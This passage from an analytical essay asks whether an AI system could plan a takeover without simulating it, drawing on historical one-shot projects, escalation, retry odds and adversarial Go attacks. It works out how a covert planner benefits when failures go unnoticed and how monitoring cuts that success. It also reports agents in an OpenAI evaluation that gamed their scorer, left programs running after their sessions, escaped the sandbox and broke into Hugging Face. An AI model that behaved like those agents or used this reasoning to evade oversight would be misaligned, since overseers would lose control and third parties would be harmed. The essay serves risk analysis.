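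Practice is even harder to get, because nobody has carried out a takeover of the kind at issue. A language model gets a form of feedback from histories of coups and wars, because training corrects its prediction of each next word. But this trains it to match what historians wrote, which may differ from what would have happened if the plotters had acted differently.

Irregular environments are a problem for simulation as well as recognition. Kahneman and Klein think experts fail at long-term political forecasts because history is too complex to predict. A planner who worked out the consequences step by step would be trying to predict the same events. A takeover in such an environment would be harder for any system, whichever method it used.

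Critics of the skeptic can reply that practice on related tasks may supply much of what is needed. The captain of Flight 232 had flown almost 30,000 hours. The NTSB also saw the pilots' cooperation as evidence that the airline's training in cockpit teamwork was valuable, though that training was not specific to hydraulic failure. An AI system could practise breaking into simulated networks, negotiating and managing projects far more often than a person could, with immediate feedback on much of it. If those skills carry over, the system might need to predict only what is new about combining them.

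But skill often carries over less well than people expect. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", and they believe it is the norm among professionals. Auditors who are good at checking accounts may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Decades of fighting other fires did not prepare the chiefs at the pumping station for burning oil tanks. Professionals also find it hard to tell where their skill ends, so a system that had practised only the parts of a takeover might be overconfident about the whole.

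An expert can sometimes recognise that a situation is unfamiliar without knowing what to do about it, as the officer did when he ordered his men out of the house. A system with that ability could at least stop relying on recognition in unfamiliar situations. It would then have to simulate, experiment or find somebody with the right experience. The chiefs at the pumping station could ask for help openly, but a system planning a takeover would have to hide why it was asking.

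## Projects that worked the first time

The crew of Flight 232 had 44 minutes to improvise a landing, but somebody planning a takeover might have years to prepare. A few large projects have had both a long time to prepare and only one chance to do something new. The people who ran them could draw on precedent, test some of the parts, and calculate or simulate some of what they could not test, but they left the rest to chance.

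### Two atomic bombs

During the Second World War, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed two kinds of atomic bomb, one using uranium and the other plutonium. The laboratory set off a plutonium bomb in the desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity, before the United States dropped another on Nagasaki. It never ran a full test of the uranium bomb, and the first one to explode destroyed Hiroshima.

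The laboratory treated the two bombs differently mainly because it could predict one much better than the other. Carr (2020), in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, reports that scientists tested every component of the uranium bomb and knew that it would work. Carr wrote this in the laboratory's own magazine 75 years after the bomb worked, so it may overstate their certainty. The National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons* is more cautious and credits field tests with easing doubts about the design. The scarcity of uranium was probably another reason. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, notes that the project expected to have enough for only one bomb by that summer, so a full test would have used it up.

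According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the plutonium bomb was so far from existing practice that nobody would risk its first trial over enemy territory. If it had failed there, the United States would have lost the advantage of surprise and might have handed Japan the plutonium. The scientists skipped a full test when they trusted their predictions, but they did not trust them for this bomb, so they used their entire supply of plutonium to test it.

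The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Atomic Archive reports that on 10 July the scientists still considered 4,000 tons the most probable yield, though they had made safety provisions for up to 20,000. In the National Security Archive's *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, James Conant, who helped direct American wartime research, recorded that everyone felt confident the bomb would explode. But guesses in the betting pool ran from zero to 18,000 tons, and perhaps to 50,000. The physicist I. I. Rabi won with 18,000, which he had picked only because others had taken all the low numbers.

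The error did not spoil the test, because the scientists mainly needed to know that the bomb would explode. A plan can work despite a bad estimate if success depends only on passing some threshold.

They also rehearsed by blowing up 108 tons of TNT on a wooden platform near the site on 7 May, according to the U.S. Army. The explosion calibrated the instruments and tested the organisation, as Atomic Archive explains, but it could not show whether the bomb would work. Afterwards the planners set a cutoff date for bringing in new equipment, because late additions might damage the wiring. Despite this preparation, nobody suggested that fallout might be a real problem until about six months before the test.

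### Apollo 11

NASA built up to the Moon landing one flight at a time. The list of flights in Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* begins in October 1961 with a rocket that carried a dummy second stage. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1971) describes the basic principle as gaining as much new experience on each flight as the equipment and the people could absorb. A smaller step would have exposed a crew to the usual dangers of spaceflight for little gain.

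Apollo 8 took three men around the Moon in December 1968. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March, and in May Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin set out in July 1969, the new parts of the mission were the last 15 kilometres of the descent, the time on the surface and the take-off.

NASA planners wrote detailed rules for every emergency they could imagine and spent many hours in simulations. One simulation may have saved the Apollo 11 landing. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes how Richard Koos, a simulation supervisor, deliberately set off a computer alarm with the code 1201 during a practice landing on 5 July, 11 days before the launch. The flight controller Steve Bales could not work out what the code meant and mistakenly called off the practice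 landing. Koos gave the team four more hours of training on alarms the next day. Bales also asked his deputy, Jack Garman, to list the codes and their meanings, according to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*.

During Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, the computer gave a 1202 alarm and then a 1201, and the controllers told the crew to continue. Nobody had predicted that the computer would be overloaded that day. But the team had met this kind of problem in a simulation and had worked out a response two weeks before the landing, which they had written down and could look up when the alarms came.

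Armstrong then found that the computer was steering towards a field of boulders. He flew past it by hand and landed with less than a minute's fuel left. He later said he had put the chance of landing on that attempt at about 50 percent.

### Curiosity

On 5 August 2012 the Curiosity rover reached the atmosphere of Mars at 5.8 kilometres per second and had about seven minutes to slow down and land. It had to land by itself because a radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth. Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* that NASA could not test the full landing sequence on Earth because the gravity and atmosphere are too different.

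Some of the technology came from Mars landings as far back as the Viking missions of the 1970s. But no spacecraft had steered itself through the Martian atmosphere before, and none had used a "sky crane", a rocket-powered platform that lowers a rover to the ground on cables. The engineers relied on a computer simulation of the whole descent. It tracked 14 separate objects, including the parachute and the weights the craft threw off, and randomly varied 682 uncertain quantities between runs.

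Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from its target. Of 8,001 simulated landings based on tracking data up to entry, fewer than 24 percent came closer. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had its own simulation, which ran a copy of the rover's flight software. JPL's *EDL Targeting and Simulation* describes how the operators combined the simulation's results with a map of dangerous ground to estimate the risk of the landing.

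The simulations were wrong in places. The thin upper atmosphere slowed the craft so much that one phase of the descent was shorter than any the simulation had predicted. This did no harm, because the craft measured its deceleration and steered to compensate. Later it slowed less than expected and lost about 340 metres of height while waiting to open its parachute, but the engineers had chosen a low landing site that left plenty of height to spare. Feedback and safety margins made up for some of what the simulations failed to predict, although the engineers had used simulation to design both.

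The rover was also lucky. A small error in its value for local gravity made it descend about 0.1 metres per second more slowly than the intended 0.75. An equal error in the other direction could have brought it to or above its limit of 0.85, which would have put a heavy load on its wheels and suspension. Way writes that the engineers had not fully appreciated this danger. They had a more detailed model of Martian gravity but had not used it in the simulation.

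### Normandy

On 6 June 1944 the Allies landed about 156,000 soldiers in German-occupied Normandy by sea and air. They had already made large landings in North Africa, Sicily and Italy. They had also attacked the French port of Dieppe in August 1942 with about 6,000 troops, most of them Canadian, and more than half were killed, wounded or captured. Historians disagree about how much the planners learned from Dieppe, but the lessons usually cited include using heavier bombardment and avoiding a direct attack on a defended port.

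The Allies would have no port in Normandy at first to supply their army, so engineers built two artificial harbours in sections and towed them across the Channel. Swimmers went ashore at night to collect sand, because planners feared that soft ground would trap vehicles. The mathematician Arthur Doodson, working near Liverpool, used two mechanical tide-predicting machines to calculate the tides for a place the Navy identified to him only as Position Z. Troops practised on similar beaches in Devon. During one rehearsal, in April 1944, German torpedo boats attacked a convoy and more than 700 Americans died.

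Parts of the plan still failed. At Omaha, one of the two American beaches, bombers missed the defences, and 27 of the 29 amphibious tanks that one battalion launched at sea sank in waves rougher than those they had trained in. Soldiers there got off the beach largely by improvising. The Allies expected to take the city of Caen on the first day but needed more than a month. Because they had landed on five beaches and had reserves, they could survive a near-disaster at one. General Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, had delayed it by a day because of a storm and had written a note taking the blame in case it failed.

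### Where tested parts meet

| Project | What had precedent | What people tested in parts | What they calculated or simulated | What they left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | Dropping large bombs from aircraft | Every component | Whether the complete bomb would explode | Whether it would work in its first full use |
| Plutonium bomb (Trinity) | Large conventional explosions | Components, instruments and the organisation | How the complete bomb would behave | The size of the explosion |
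| Apollo 11 | Earlier Apollo flights and robotic Moon landings | Almost everything except the final descent and the take-off | The landing and many possible emergencies | The ground at the landing site, and which emergencies would happen |
| Curiosity | Earlier Mars landings | Components, such as the landing radar | The whole descent, thousands of times | The atmosphere on the day, and the direction of the gravity error |
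| Normandy | Landings in the Mediterranean, and Dieppe | Vehicles, units and landing drills | Tides, supplies and timetables | The weather after the first day, and much of the German response |

The skeptic's third premise, that success far from precedent requires simulation, fits this record well. When people reached a step nobody had tried, they predicted what would happen instead of relying on what had worked before. They usually put the prediction in writing and often checked it by a second method.

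But in most of these projects, engineers had to predict only a few new things, mainly how tested parts would work together for the first time. If testing raises the chance of success for 45 steps of the earlier fifty-step plan from 95 to 99.9 percent each and leaves the other five at 95, the whole plan's chance of success rises from about 8 percent to about 74 percent (0.999^45 × 0.95^5). Curiosity is the exception, because its engineers had to simulate the whole descent.

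### Castle Bravo and Ariane 5

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the designers' prediction as five to six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. They had left out a reaction in part of the fuel, which contributed far more energy than they expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

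The Trinity prediction was off by a factor of about five, and the Castle Bravo prediction by about two and a half. But the Trinity scientists knew they were unsure, and their guesses varied enormously, while the Castle Bravo prediction gave a narrow range that was wrong. Repeating the Castle Bravo calculation would not have helped, because every repetition would have left out the same reaction. Randomly varying the values in a model, as the Curiosity engineers did, protects against errors in those values but not against a cause the model omits.

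The bomb worked and proved that the new fuel was practical. A planner can get the intended effect and still be harmed by a side effect that nobody foresaw. In a covert plan, that side effect might be a clue that leads investigators to the rest of the plan.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, even though its makers had tested its components. It carried two copies of a unit that measured its movements. According to Furniss, a journalist at FlightGlobal, this unit had flown on 57 successful launches of the previous rocket, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the tests of the unit were rigorous, but none used Ariane 5's flight path, on which horizontal speed built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4's.

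About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number in the unit's software grew too large for the space the programmers had given it, and the unit shut down. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason, because it ran the same software. The main computer read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

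The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The Inquiry Board presumes that engineers kept it because they did not want to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. This resembles applying a learned habit to a situation it did not fit.

Engineers had also simulated the complete flight many times, but with software in place of the real units. They had planned to include most of each real unit, but decided in 1992 that qualifying the units separately was enough. The Board concluded that including them could have revealed the fault. When investigators later ran the real software with data from the flight, the units failed as they had in the air. The skeptic can cite this as a case where long precedent and tested parts were not enough and simulation would have helped. But it also shows how easily people can run many simulations and leave out the part that later fails.

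### Prediction outside anyone's head

Much of the prediction in these projects took place on paper or in machines. By the end of the war, Los Alamos employed about 25 people to calculate by hand. Lewis describes how their first supervisor, Mary Frankel, wrote instructions that split each problem into small pieces so several people could work on it at once. They did the more important calculations twice. For the largest problems, the laboratory used punched-card machines, which ran day and night, six days a week. The first such problem took three months. The operators then learned to run two or three problems at the same time by colour-coding the cards, which helped cut the time to about three weeks.

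The physicist Richard Feynman got permission to tell the machine operators what they were working on. Nobody told the people at the desk calculators, so they helped predict how a bomb would behave without knowing it. The physicists who set up the problems understood them, but nobody had to follow the whole calculation in their head.

An AI system could divide the work in the same way. If an agent writes a simulation and runs it before acting, as GPT-6 Astra did on a small scale in the maze, the program serves as its world model, even if LeCun is right about the language model alone. The fourth premise, that current systems cannot simulate well enough, therefore has to be true of a system together with its tools, which is harder to defend.

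The skeptic can answer that such a program still needs the right rules. Physics supplies them for a falling spacecraft, although physicists can miss one, as they did before the Castle Bravo test. It does not supply them for human opponents. The Normandy planners could calculate the tides well in advance, but they were wrong by more than a month about when they would take Caen. External calculation would help an AI system much more with the technical steps of a takeover than with predicting the people who might resist it.

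These projects also had government backing. Their leaders could hire thousands of people, consult any expert they wanted and detonate 108 tons of TNT as a rehearsal. A covert planner could use the same methods of calculation but would find it much harder to test the parts.

### Forgotten failures

Famous cases can show how a project can succeed the first time, but not how likely that is, because people write about the Moon landing more often than about projects that failed at once and ended. Suppose 100 projects each get one attempt, and 10 succeed. If historians write about nine of the 10 successes and nine of the 90 failures, half of the projects in their books will be successes, although the real rate is 10 percent.

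Mars landings are a useful check because the failures are well known. Way counts Curiosity as only the seventh success. By then roughly as many landers had crashed, fallen silent or missed the planet, although several were on early Soviet missions with much poorer technology. Even a complete count would not show how likely a random plan is to succeed, because officials, like coup plotters, usually go ahead only when they expect to succeed.

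Selection effects also weaken the skeptic's use of these cases. The designers of Castle Bravo and Ariane 5 made explicit predictions too, so prediction does not distinguish the successes from the failures. And no space agency has tried to land a rover on Mars without simulating the descent, so there are no projects without prediction to use as a comparison. The successes show that careful organisations predict before they act, but not that they could only have succeeded by doing so.

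## Small trials before the large attempt

NASA could not rehearse the whole Moon landing, but each Apollo flight went only a little beyond the last, so the landing had few untried parts. A system might use the same method instead of foresight. It would try something small, observe the result, keep what worked and raise the stakes slightly, until the final step closely resembled one it had already taken. Because each step would set a precedent for the next, the system could end up far from its training data without the counterfactual simulation that the skeptic's third premise requires.

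Rita Crundwell, who ran the finances of the small city of Dixon, Illinois, gradually increased her thefts from the city. In 1990 she opened a secret bank account in its name. She stole less than $200,000 in 1991 and more than $5 million in 2008, and over $50 million in all. Each year she needed to know only that last year's method had worked and that this year's sum was not much larger, so she didn't have to foresee twenty years of consequences.

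Escalation has three requirements, and Crundwell's theft met all of them for a long time. Partial success must be visible, and she could see that the money had arrived and that no auditor had asked about it. Failure must be survivable, and she could have explained an early payment as a bookkeeping error. Small-scale results must also carry over to a larger scale, and hers did because the same people checked the accounts in the same way each year. Although she knew what got past these usual checks, she had not learned what would happen when somebody else did her job. In 2011 a colleague who was covering for her asked the bank for all the city's statements and found the secret account, which led to her arrest in April 2012.

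A planner also has to decide how quickly to increase the size of the trials. Going from one computer to a million takes 20 rounds of doubling, but only six if each round is ten times larger than the last. If every round carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of remaining undiscovered is 36 percent after 20 rounds and 74 percent after six. But a tenfold increase is more likely to bring surprises than a doubling.

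### The price of a failed attempt

In the earlier multiplication of step success rates, a single failure ended the plan. Suppose instead that a planner can retry a failed step as long as nobody has noticed the failure. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt, and q the chance of eventually completing the step unnoticed. Either the first attempt works, or it fails unnoticed and the planner is back at the start with the same chance q:

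q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × q

Solving for q gives

q = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

A plan of 32 such steps succeeds with probability q^32:

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Defenders notice every failure | They notice half | They notice one in ten | They notice one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% | 73% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 97% | Over 99% |

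A planner that fails half the time but rarely attracts attention does about as well as one that almost never fails but is always caught when it does (73 and 72 percent). The odds of completing a step unnoticed are p / ((1 − p) × d), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that a failure is noticed, so making failures a hundred times less noticeable helps as much as improving the odds of success a hundredfold. A system that predicts badly can therefore make up for it if its failures usually go unnoticed.

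The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that p and d stay the same, and that the planner has time for any number of retries. Real attempts break these assumptions, which can make success more or less likely than the formula implies. An agent that learns from its failures will raise p, but defenders also learn from them, which raises d. Some steps may also fail for a reason that retrying cannot remove. If each step has a 5 percent chance of being one that the agent can never do, and the agent always manages the others, it completes the 32-step plan only 19 percent of the time, however rarely anyone notices its failures.

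### A network with no defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. The attack runs from a first look around to complete control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

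In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce the difference between three and six. But in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, so the improvement is probably real.

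The simulated network is well suited to trial and error. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the network's 32 steps form nine milestones that the testers use to score progress. An agent inside a network also sees signs of progress, such as a password that works. AISI included no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so failure sets the agent back very little, and d in the formula was zero.

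If d is zero and retries are unlimited, the formula predicts that every attempt will eventually succeed. Mythos Preview's failures must therefore have had some other cause, such as a step it could not do or too little time. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit might have helped, by allowing either more retries or more reasoning.

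Even light monitoring could change the result. Suppose an agent needs ten tries per step on average. It will eventually complete all 32 steps if nobody is watching. If defenders notice one failure in 100 and stop the attack when they do, it will complete them only 6 percent of the time. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add defenders to its tests.

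### Trial and foresight in the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks, in an environment it had built to keep them off the internet. In July 2026, some of the AI agents got out and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Most of those that joined the attack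 seem to have done so to look for information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the agents' behaviour to much smaller events during training. The agents did not follow a plan that led from the start to Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some links it needed. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent used the same service to leave a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly with the help of information in such notes, and in late June they gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July and blocked the routes they had used, but agents found another way to the internet within two days.

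OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by exploiting their surroundings, and that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. The behavior could escalate without any agent intending it, because each agent was trying to finish its own task and later agents started from what earlier ones had found or what training had reinforced.

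The agents also experimented deliberately in July. Those with little time left on their own tasks volunteered for tests that might ruin their results, and shared what they learned. One agent tried to force its computer to restart and never reported back. The failure ended that agent's run, but the rest of the group could continue, and others warned everybody not to repeat the test.

Each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scorer treated that answer. Some agents left behind small programs to post information about the scorer to the message board after their runs ended. Most of these programs failed, but one revealed part of how the scorer ran. Many copies of a system have an advantage over a single planner here, because one copy's final attempt can serve as a trial for the others.

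The agents did reason ahead, mostly about the next step or two. One had prepared a risky experiment to run when it submitted its answer. It estimated the possible benefit at under 5 percent and the risk to its own result at perhaps more than 20 percent, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. A coordinating agent compared several ways of tricking the scorer, asked what each could achieve, and assigned other agents to work on them.

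The agents' longer predictions were often poor. One agent noticed a similar gap between two waves of computer restarts, predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to hurry, but the wave came much later. Wijk and colleagues had AI models sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classed 97 as interested in the scorer and 44 as exploring in case they found something useful. Agents often had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them.

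The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Early on, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks without the attack by submitting those answers.

OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. That is true of the break-in, where trial got the agents into a company's systems. But they had gone there for a way to trick the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues report that the agents did not find a general one in the period they studied.

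This evidence suggests that the agents found most of their route by trial and error, reasoning a short way ahead to choose what to try next. Neither investigation measured how much of the route came from trial and how much from reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI models to read more than a thousand very long records. They warn that those models may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Hacking also has many precedents, so the agents were applying familiar kinds of steps to a new target.

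The incident also shows why d should be the chance that somebody notices a failure and then ends the attempt, which can be much lower than the chance of noticing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not have to stop. However, they knew the activity came from their own test, and a company that found a stranger doing the same might have reacted faster.

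### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo also tried repeatedly, but never reached the scale it wanted. On 20 March 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* counts this as the sect's third release within a year. In the first, in March 1994, the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto that June. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

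The earlier attacks also put the sect in danger, although the series looks like successful escalation. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found chemical traces linked to sarin near the sect's main compound. The sect destroyed much of its stock, then attacked Tokyo with a hurriedly made batch when it expected a police raid. The attack killed far fewer people than a group hoping for an apocalyptic war had in mind.

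The sect released biological agents several times, but its biological weapons programme failed completely. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect. But persistence was not enough, because when a release made nobody ill, the sect could not easily tell which part of the work had gone wrong and could not see partial success. In the chemical programme, by contrast, it could see the effect of an attack within hours.

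Skill was another obstacle. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the sect, said that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained person can follow a chemical recipe. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* explains that Danzig's team relied on interviews with members, some of them on death row, which limits the evidence about the sect's methods. It is still clear that the group had money, scientists and several years for its trials, but did not get from small biological attempts to a working biological weapon.

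### Steps with no small version

The strongest reason to doubt escalation is that some steps have no harmless small version. Plotters cannot tell one regiment that the government has fallen without the rest of the army finding out, and they cannot take the announcement back if the regiment refuses to join them. Other steps can be tried on a small scale, but the trial shows little about the large attempt. A rumour that leads 50 customers to empty their accounts does not show what will happen when so many people want their money that the bank runs out of cash.

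A small trial can also reveal the plan. Suppose a plotter needs to recruit ten officers. Each conversation is a low-stakes trial of his persuasiveness, but it is also part of the conspiracy, and an officer who refuses may report him. Each officer has a 50 percent chance of agreeing, and one in ten of those who refuse reports him. He can replace an officer who refuses quietly, so the retry formula applies, and he has a 39 percent chance of recruiting all ten before anyone reports him. If half of those who refuse report him, his chance is about 2 percent.

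A critic of the skeptic can reply that a system can practise dangerous steps elsewhere, for example in a simulator, where an agent can fail thousands of times without alerting anyone. The AISI test is one such simulator, although AISI built it to measure models, not to train them. An agent trained in a good enough simulator might later act from learned habit alone. But the skeptic can fairly say that the simulation still happens, just at an earlier stage, because whoever built the simulator had to get the consequences right.

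Legitimate work provides practice without a simulator because its results are real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence that such practice can carry over to other tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this led them to improvise channels when the tool was unavailable. The research model was also trained while the first message board was in use. By July, its agents had a habit of looking for one another, which had begun in tasks unrelated to Hugging Face.

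But ordinary work gives little practice at the steps that only a takeover requires. An assistant that negotiates contracts all day learns how people bargain when both sides want a deal and a failed negotiation usually means one lost sale. It learns little about how those people would behave if they thought it was trying to take control of their company.

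## Opponents who adapt

People who discover an attempt to take over their company or country usually try to stop it. So a skeptic who has conceded that every step of a takeover has a precedent can still argue from adaptive opposition, meaning opponents who notice a plan and change their behaviour in response. Their responses put the planner in a situation that the plan itself helped create and that no past data describe. The theorem on general agents does not help here because it assumes that the environment's rules never change.

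### Two roads and one police car

Suppose a smuggler drives goods across a border every night by one of two roads. The police can watch only one road. If they pick his road, he loses that night's goods but can try again.

A best response is the choice that does best against what the other side is doing. The best response to an opponent's past behaviour can be the worst possible plan if the opponent adapts. If the police watch the south road nine nights in ten and the north road otherwise, a smuggler's best response is to take the north road every night, and he gets through 90 percent of the time. But once the police notice, their best response is to watch the north road every night, and he never gets through if he keeps taking it.

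A strategy's exploitability is how much more an opponent gets by responding to it in the best possible way than they would get if both sides played perfectly. In this game, perfect play means choosing a road by tossing a coin, and the police then stop half the shipments. If the smuggler's strategy is to take the north road 70 percent of the time, the police can stop 70 percent of shipments, so its exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If he always takes the north road, it is 0.5, and if he tosses a coin, it is zero.

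Flipping a coin protects the smuggler from police who adapt, without requiring him to predict anything, which is a problem for the skeptic. But the smuggler has to know the rules of the game to see that a fair coin is the right one. The coin also guarantees him only a 50 percent chance of success, and he loses that guarantee if the police buy a second car.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem in 1976. In the data economists then used, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and many concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that such patterns come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, their expectations change, and the pattern may disappear.

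Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation, because firms hire more when prices rise ahead of wages. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 6 percent, unemployment falls to 3 percent. But once workers expect 6 percent, they ask for pay rises to match, and unemployment goes back to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6.

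An AI system that learned from records of how officials, banks and voters behave would have the same problem, because those records come from times when nobody thought an AI system was trying to take over. Lucas's argument does not show how much or how quickly behavior would change, and many economists ignored it in practice. Expectations can take years to change, and a plan might be finished by then.

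The critique gives some support to the skeptic's third premise, that success far from precedent requires simulation. A forecaster can still predict how people will respond to a new policy by reasoning from what they want and what they now expect. That requires a world model of the opponents, and using it before trying the plan is counterfactual simulation.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against fixed copies of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural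 network to predict its replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). After Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against early passing, this adversary lost every game.

They trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The trick also worked without the patch:

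| KataGo's search per move (steps) | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Searching 10 million steps per move takes KataGo more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary was a poor player that lost to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the adversary captured its ring of stones.

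One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo lost even though it simulates moves using the exact rules of Go. Its search relies on a learned estimate of which positions are good, and that estimate was badly wrong about rings of stones. Searching further ahead helped, but not enough. This suggests that an AI system that simulates well could still fail against people who steer it into situations it evaluates poorly.

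But an AI system could also be the attacker. A company with fixed security procedures resembles the fixed copy of KataGo, since an attacker can practise on a replica and needs only one trick that works. Wang and colleagues' adversary found its trick by practising at length and predicting KataGo's moves. The trick then became a precedent that a human expert could learn from the records.

### What later defences achieved

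In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched only a little. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the same version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued practice with ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

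| Defence | Wins by attacks already known | Wins by a newly trained attack (65,536 steps of search) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions | None by the original attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% by the original attack | 78% |

In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. But the defended programs were still vulnerable to new attacks, most of them versions of the ring trick.

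The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, one new attack on KataGo's December 2023 network won 65 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, but only 27 percent when it searched 65,536. Every defended program also stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, as human defenders can.

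### The poison pill

When Inco bought the battery maker ESB in 1974, it bypassed ESB's managers with a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders. In *Pills, Polls, and Professors Redux*, the lawyer Martin Lipton says he invented a defence against such offers, the poison pill, in the summer of 1982. According to Macey (1998), the pill gives the target's shareholders the right to buy shares in the bidding company at a huge discount if the two companies merge.

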